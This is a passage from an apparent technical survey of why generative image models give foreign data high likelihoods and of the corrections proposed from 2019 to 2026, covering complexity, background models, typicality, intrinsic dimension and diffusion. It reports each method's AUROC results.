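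The correction can also make a working detector worse. In Schirrmeister and colleagues' test, a PixelCNN++ trained on SVHN detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.979 using likelihood alone, but subtracting the PNG size reduced this to 0.768. *Resultant* (2024) explains that subtraction changes the average gap in scores between foreign and training images by the training images' average compressed size minus the foreign images'. If the foreign images are more complex, this difference is negative and the gap shrinks.

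Osada and colleagues therefore model complexity and likelihood together rather than subtracting complexity. They fit a simple distribution to the combinations found in the training images and flag unusual ones. With PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, the method gave AUROCs of 0.95 on SVHN and 0.75 on TinyImageNet. They tested the method only on differences between whole datasets and left the detection of new kinds of object for future work.

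### Comparing with a background model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used a second trained model instead of a compressor. They divided an input into background, such as the black area around a shirt, and meaningful content, such as the shirt itself. In FashionMNIST, the proportion of black pixels correlated with the likelihood at 0.85, so a digit on a mostly black square could easily receive a higher likelihood than a shirt.

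To cancel the background's contribution, Ren and colleagues train one model on the original data and another on copies in which they have replaced a random share of the values, usually 10% to 20%. The replacements should destroy much of the meaningful structure but leave the general statistics of the background. The score is

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

where p₀ is the background model, and a low score is suspicious. If the two models assign the same probability to the background, those terms cancel and only the meaningful content affects the score. This requires that background and content be roughly independent and that both models learn the background equally well.

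With PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST, the AUROC against MNIST rose from 0.091 to 0.996. With CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it rose from 0.095 to 0.931. But the method needs a suitable replacement rate, which the researchers chose using other OOD data (pictures of letters for the first test and greyscale CIFAR-10 images for the second). They report that simulated OOD data can serve the same purpose. The method may also depend on the model. Umapathi and colleagues found that it performed poorly with their simpler PixelCNN++, and Osada and colleagues got only 0.54 on SVHN in their comparison of methods for flows.

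Ren and colleagues studied out-of-distribution detection in genomics. A classifier that identifies bacteria from DNA will encounter species discovered after it was trained, and it may confidently assign them to known classes. They trained a sequence model on DNA fragments of 250 letters from ten classes of bacteria known before 2011 and tested it on 60 classes discovered after 2016. The model's likelihood distinguished the new classes from the known ones with an AUROC of only 0.626.

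The likelihood depended heavily on GC-content, the percentage of the letters G and C in a fragment. GC-content ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria, but an unfamiliar species can have much the same GC-content as a familiar one. The background model reduced this dependence and raised the AUROC to 0.755, while the best classifier-based method tested reached 0.697. Likelihood therefore confuses general statistics with meaningful content in DNA as well as in images, although the correction helped much less with DNA.

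A background model can also be trained on broader data than the main model. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained one on 80 Million Tiny Images and got an AUROC of 0.944 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN with PixelCNN++. Unlike PNG, this background model did not worsen detection when SVHN was the training set. On CIFAR-100 its AUROC was 0.635, better than Serrà and colleagues' score but still weak.

Umapathi and colleagues used a single model to compare an image's likelihood with that of rotated and mirrored copies, which keep most local detail but disturb the larger arrangement. Under a model trained on faces, turning an image upside down lowered the likelihood of a face but barely changed that of a traffic sign. Combined with a filter for images of very low likelihood, this method reached about 0.95 on SVHN.

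These corrections could weaken PixelDefend's original detector. If adversarial images have low likelihood because the perturbation adds complexity, subtracting the compressed size would remove some of the signal that the rank test uses. The remaining signal would depend on how much more the perturbation raises BPD than it raises the compressed size. Pure noise still gets an AUROC of 1.000 under S, but that result may not carry over to perturbations of at most 8 colour steps, which change an image far less.

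## 2019 to 2026: Density, probability mass and whether better models would help

The corrections for complexity and background changed the score but did not explain the models' samples. A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gives house numbers a higher density than photographs of animals and vehicles, but none of the pictures it generates look like house numbers. This is possible because the probability of drawing a sample from a region depends on the region's volume as well as its density.

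### Where a Gaussian's samples lie

In a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value of a CIFAR-10 image, samples typically fall far from the point of highest density. Each coordinate is an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. At distance r from the centre, the log-density is a constant minus r²/2, so the density is highest at the centre. A sample's squared distance from the centre is the sum of 3,072 squared draws that average 1 each, so it is about 3,072, and the distance is about √3,072 ≈ 55.4. The log-density there is 3,072/2 = 1,536 natural-log units, or about 2,200 bits, lower than at the centre.

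Nearly all samples lie between 53 and 58 units from the centre. The density is far higher near the centre, but that region has very little volume. The volume of a thin shell grows as the 3,071st power of its radius, and up to a radius of about 55 this growth outweighs the fall in density.

The shell is the Gaussian's typical set. For any distribution, the typical set contains the points whose log-density is close to the average for samples:

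|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

H is the entropy, the average of −log p(x) over samples, and ε is a small tolerance. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues conjectured that images of house numbers score high under Glow for the same reason that the centre of a Gaussian does. The plain grey square that scored higher than the average CIFAR-10 image would be another example of this effect.

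### A test for likelihoods that are too high

If the conjecture is right, a detector should flag likelihoods that are too high as well as those that are too low. Nalisnick and colleagues' test takes a batch of M inputs from the same source, averages their negative log-likelihoods and measures how far this average is from the training images' average. They set the threshold by drawing many batches of M held-out genuine images and choosing a distance that 99% of the batches stayed below.

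The table gives the percentage of foreign batches that the test flagged. NotMNIST contains pictures of letters.

| Model and training set | Foreign images | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2 | 20 | 74 |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 56 | 100 | 100 |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1 | 1 | 1 |

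Larger batches help because averaging reduces the effect of random variation between images, while the gap between the datasets stays the same. But a classifier's user often has only one image to judge. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, applied the test to single images and got an AUROC of 0.790 for a CIFAR-10 model against SVHN, compared with 0.105 for likelihood alone. The test most strongly flagged genuine CIFAR-10 images with plain backgrounds, since some images in that dataset are very simple.

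The results are weak evidence for the conjecture. An ordinary t-test, which also compares average likelihoods but doesn't use typical sets, flagged 44% of the SVHN pairs and all the batches of ten. Any two-sided test will succeed if the averages differ enough, whatever the cause, and will fail if they coincide, as they did for NotMNIST under PixelCNN. With a Glow model trained on CelebA, the average likelihood of CIFAR images was closer to that of the training faces than the held-out faces' average was.

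A two-sided version of PixelDefend's rank test would presumably flag the grey square. It would protect less well against Uesato and colleagues' attacker, who could stop raising an image's likelihood once it reached the average for genuine photographs.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* objects that typicality depends on which property one measures. The Gaussian's central point is highly atypical in its distance from the centre but perfectly typical in the average of its coordinates, because that average is close to 0 for nearly every sample. The typicality test also wrongly accepts a point whose 3,072 coordinates all equal 1, because it lies at exactly the typical distance, although no sample would ever look like that.

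### High density in a tiny volume

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, also distinguish density from probability mass, but they look for regions of high density and little mass around simple images. They use local intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which one can move from an image and stay among the images the model is likely to generate. A simple image has fewer such directions than a complex one.

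They illustrate this with a three-dimensional model that mixes two Gaussians. One stands for the training data and is a thin sheet, with standard deviation σ in two directions and a much smaller ε in the third. The other stands for the foreign data and is a thin thread, with standard deviation σ in one direction and ε in two. The model draws from the thread with a very small probability δ. Dividing the peak densities gives

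thread's peak / sheet's peak = (δ / (1 − δ)) × (σ / ε)

so the thread has the higher peak whenever ε is smaller than about σδ. Suppose σ = 1, δ is one in a million and ε is one in a hundred million. The density at the centre of the thread is then 100 times that at the centre of the sheet, but only one sample in a million comes from the thread. The thread's volume is smaller by a factor of 100 million, which more than cancels its higher density.

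This also explains why the paradox occurs in only one direction. If the foreign images were more complex than the training images, a high density around them would cover a large volume, and the model would often generate them. The geometry doesn't explain why house numbers in particular fall in a dense region. Kamkari and colleagues explain that with the earlier finding that flows learn local pixel correlations, which house numbers share with photographs.

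Their detector accepts an image only if its likelihood and its estimated intrinsic dimension each exceed a threshold. For a flow, they estimate the dimension from the matrix of derivatives that describes how small changes in the noise change the image. They count the directions that have more than a negligible effect, using the training images to set the cutoff.

For a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the two-threshold method raised the AUROC against SVHN from 0.063 to 0.936, and against CelebA only from 0.391 to 0.655. With a model trained on SVHN, the AUROC against CIFAR-10 stayed at 0.987, whereas subtracting the compressed size reduced it to 0.771. But the comparison favours the two-threshold method. For each false-alarm rate, the reported AUROC uses the best pair of thresholds, which a user without foreign images could not identify. One available pair leaves the intrinsic dimension unused,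 so the result can never be worse than with likelihood alone.

### Diffusion models

Diffusion models, which Song helped to found after PixelDefend, generate much better images than the models of 2018. Running a diffusion model as a continuous flow also makes it possible to compute a density. Kamkari and colleagues did this with a model trained on CIFAR-10 and got an AUROC of 0.064 against SVHN, almost the same as the flow model's result.

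*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Goodier and Campbell, 2023) traced the problem to how diffusion models learn. A diffusion model trains by predicting the noise added to an image, and its average error over all noise levels gives an estimate of the likelihood. Faint noise is easier to pick out against a plain image than a detailed one. A model trained on FashionMNIST had lower errors on MNIST digits than on clothing at low noise levels, but higher errors at high ones. A model trained on CIFAR-10 had lower errors on SVHN than on CIFAR-10 at every noise level.

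Goodier and Campbell therefore compared the error at low noise levels with the error over all levels. This gives a background correction without a second model. Their AUROC on CIFAR-10 against SVHN was between 0.947 and 0.964, depending on the cut-off. Their uncorrected score, which gives extra weight to high noise levels, had already reached 0.941, so the correction added little. Kamkari and colleagues adapted the method to their own diffusion model and got 0.829.

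### Is the model wrong, or the use of density?

Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath rejected the typical-set explanation in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2021). Bomatter and colleagues summarise the paper as attributing the failures to errors in the fitted model. If an image of a house number could never occur among CIFAR-10's photographs, its true density is zero, so a model that gives it a high density has estimated that density incorrectly.

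Kamkari and colleagues agree that the two kinds of image probably do not overlap, but they doubt that poor fit causes the higher likelihoods. Their flow trained on FashionMNIST gave MNIST digits higher likelihoods than its own generated samples. The flow describes the distribution of those samples exactly, so fitting error cannot explain the difference.

The two positions are closer than they seem, since Kamkari and colleagues accept that the model's density differs from the true one around the foreign images. Their example adds a reason why training would not remove the error. In the mixture with the sheet and the thread, the thread takes one millionth of the probability away from the training data. This lowers the log-likelihood of each training image by about 0.0000014 bits, so a model could improve greatly by the usual measure and still keep the thread.

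Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use a formula from Anthony Caterini and Gabriel Loaiza-Ganem that helps to locate the disagreement. For training distribution P, foreign distribution Q and model p,

E_P[log p(x)] − E_Q[log p(x)] = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P)

KL(Q‖p), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how badly p describes data from Q and is zero if p and Q are identical. A negative total means the foreign data score higher on average. For a perfect model, KL(P‖p) is zero, but the total can still be negative if Q has much lower entropy than P. In the earlier example of a Gaussian with variance 1 and foreign data with variance 0.25, KL(Q‖p) is 0.318 per value and the entropy difference is −0.693. Their sum is −0.375, the advantage calculated earlier.

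However, if Q contains images that are impossible under the training distribution P, KL(Q‖p) is infinite for a perfect model and the paradox disappears. The two Gaussians avoid this because every input from one is possible, however rare, under the other. Nobody knows the true distributions of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but Kamkari and colleagues suggest it is plausible to assume that they don't overlap.

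Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue more generally that using likelihoods to detect anomalies relies on strong unstated assumptions. They base this conclusion on how densities change under a reparametrization, a reversible change in the numbers used to describe the data.

A one-dimensional example shows that ranking points by density depends on how the data are recorded. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x. The density is 1.8 at x = 0.9 and 0.2 at x = 0.1, so a likelihood-based detector would rate 0.1 as more likely to be out-of-distribution. Recording each value as y = x³ loses no information, but it divides the density by the slope of the change, 3x², which gives 2/(3x). The density is now 0.74 at the point that was 0.9 and 6.67 at the point that was 0.1, so the detector's ranking reverses. Recording y = x² instead would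 give every point a density of 1. All three densities are correct, and they give the same probability for every corresponding range of values.

A flow's ranking of images can therefore depend on a choice as incidental as the brightness scale. The ratio of two densities does not, because changing the scale divides both densities by the same slope, which cancels. This is another reason to prefer the ideal score that Paplhám and colleagues describe. A density of zero stays zero under any such change, so the argument matters only for out-of-distribution inputs where the training density is above zero.

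The argument does not apply directly to PixelCNN, which assigns probabilities to discrete images. Relabelling the 256 colour values reversibly leaves every image's probability unchanged, because there is no slope to divide by. PixelCNN still showed the paradox in 2018, so a change of variables cannot be the whole explanation.

Discrete probabilities have a related weakness, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* illustrates with a dataset of 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If dogs and cats are equally common, and so are the breeds within each species, each dog breed has a probability of 0.0005 and each cat breed 0.05. A detector based on these probabilities would rate every dog as 100 times as suspicious as any cat, even though neither would be suspicious if the detector used the probability of each species, which is 0.5.

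### When a worse model detects better

The same paper argues that modelling the training data and detecting foreign data are different aims, and that getting better at one can make a model worse at the other. In its simplest example, the training data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and the foreign data from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The model is also a normal distribution with variance 1, but its mean μ can be adjusted. At μ = 0 the model matches the training distribution exactly, and using its likelihood to detect foreign data gives an AUROC of 0.855. Moving μ to −3 makes the model fit the training data very poorly but raises the AUROC to 0.921, the highest possible for these two distributions.

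The perfect model does worse because it gives −2 and 2 the same score, although the foreign data are rarely near −2. The poor model's error happens to help with these data, but if they had been centred on −2, its AUROC would have been 0.081. The example shows that a better fit need not improve detection, but it is no reason to prefer bad models when the foreign data are unknown.

The paper found similar conflicts in real data. It fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the features that a ResNet-50 classifier extracts from ImageNet pictures, then gradually replaced the measured covariance with a trivial one. This made the fit worse, but detection of new classes improved at every step. Among RealNVP flows of different sizes trained on CelebA, those with the lowest likelihoods on faces detected CIFAR-10 images poorly, but beyond a certain point detection got worse as the likelihoods improved.

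It also tested a Diffusion Transformer, a modern image generator trained on ImageNet, using the model's noise-prediction error as the score. This worked reasonably well on iNaturalist's photographs of plants and animals but failed badly on close-up pictures of textures. The model could often reconstruct noisy textures accurately although it had not been trained on them, so better image generation had not removed the bias towards inputs with predictable detail.

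The paper suggests modelling only those attributes that separate familiar from foreign inputs, which requires deciding in advance what should count as foreign. Song had already moved from pixels to more abstract attributes in *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models* (Shao, Song and Ermon, 2020), which models the features that a classifier extracts and finds that its errors tend to occur where those features have low probability. Shao, Song and Ermon used this to detect ordinary test-set mistakes, adversarial images and OOD inputs. PixelDefend's hypothesis also links errors to low probability, but here the probability depends on the classifier.

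However, classifier features can also fail to distinguish out-of-distribution inputs from training classes. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, a network trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs almost the same features as cats. A detector based on feature-space distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537.

### Repairs in 2026

Kim and Yoon tried to reverse the entropy difference in the formula above. They add random noise to each test image before computing its likelihood, with more noise for images that resemble the training set less. The noise makes those images more complex and lowers their likelihood. They measure resemblance using features from a separate classifier trained on ImageNet.

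Bomatter and colleagues used a continuous flow to turn each image back into noise, then tested the noise instead of using the likelihood. For a genuine image, the resulting 3,072 numbers should look like independent draws from a bell curve. One statistic measures how far their distribution is from that curve, another measures the correlation between neighbouring values, and the score is the more anomalous of the two results. This method would detect the point whose coordinates all equal 1, which the typicality test misses.

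The table compares these methods with Kamkari and colleagues' detector. All the models were trained on CIFAR-10, and each pair of numbers gives the AUROC for likelihood alone and then for the new method.

| Method | SVHN | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Two thresholds, flow | 0.063 → 0.936 | 0.391 → 0.655 |
| Two thresholds, diffusion model | 0.064 → 0.944 | 0.360 → 0.648 |
| Noise scaled by resemblance | 0.026 → 0.992 | 0.635 → 0.983 |
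| Test in noise space | 0.105 → 0.946 | 0.496 → 0.671 |

Kim and Yoon's AUROCs are the highest, but the likelihood contributes little to them. Resemblance alone, without any flow, scored 0.995 on SVHN and 0.989 on CelebA. When they gave the flow only noise of the chosen strength, without the test image, the AUROC on SVHN was still 0.994, so the flow was in effect measuring how much noise they had added.

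They also tested artificially unreliable resemblance scores, using a flow trained on SVHN, with CIFAR-10 as the foreign set. The combined method reached 0.816, compared with 0.759 for resemblance alone. But the flow's unmodified likelihood scores 0.997 on that pair, so adding the noise had removed most of its advantage.

The noise-space test needs no outside classifier, and its gains are harder to attribute to something else. On CIFAR-10 photographs with 19 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur, snow and compression, its average AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.69 for typicality and 0.59 for likelihood. It was weakest on changes in contrast, at 0.60. Large plain backgrounds remained visible in the noise even for genuine CIFAR-10 images, which caused false alarms. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that the network's architecture is the reason the backgrounds remain visible.

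Even a perfect flow would not solve this problem. Rotating the noise does not change its standard Gaussian distribution, so two flows that differ only by such a rotation model the images equally well. But the rotation could move the point whose coordinates all equal 1 to a point that passes both checks. The score therefore depends on which of many equally good flows training finds, much as a density depends on the choice of variables.

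Bhumika, Vidhya and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, returned to discrete data and batches. A probabilistic circuit builds a complicated distribution from simple ones by repeatedly multiplying them and taking weighted averages. It gives the likelihood of the whole input and of many smaller groups of variables. Their test compares the batch averages of these likelihoods with the values the circuit predicts, which they can calculate exactly.

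They trained circuits on one class at a time and used the other classes as foreign data. On black-and-white MNIST digits reduced to 7 × 7 pixels, the test flagged 99.7% of foreign batches of ten, the overall likelihood 90.5% and typicality 94.4%. On five tabular datasets, the test flagged 71.6%, the overall likelihood 27.6% and typicality 35.2%. On single digits, typicality did better than the test, flagging 62.4% against 41.9%.

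Model error became a problem again with larger batches. The researchers set the test to raise false alarms 5% of the time, and on batches of 1,000 samples drawn from the 7 × 7 circuits themselves, the actual rate was 6.5%. On genuine digits it was 17.8%, rising to 82.3% at the full 28 × 28 resolution. Batches this large reveal small differences between the circuit and the real digits, so the test rejects data from the class the circuit was trained on.
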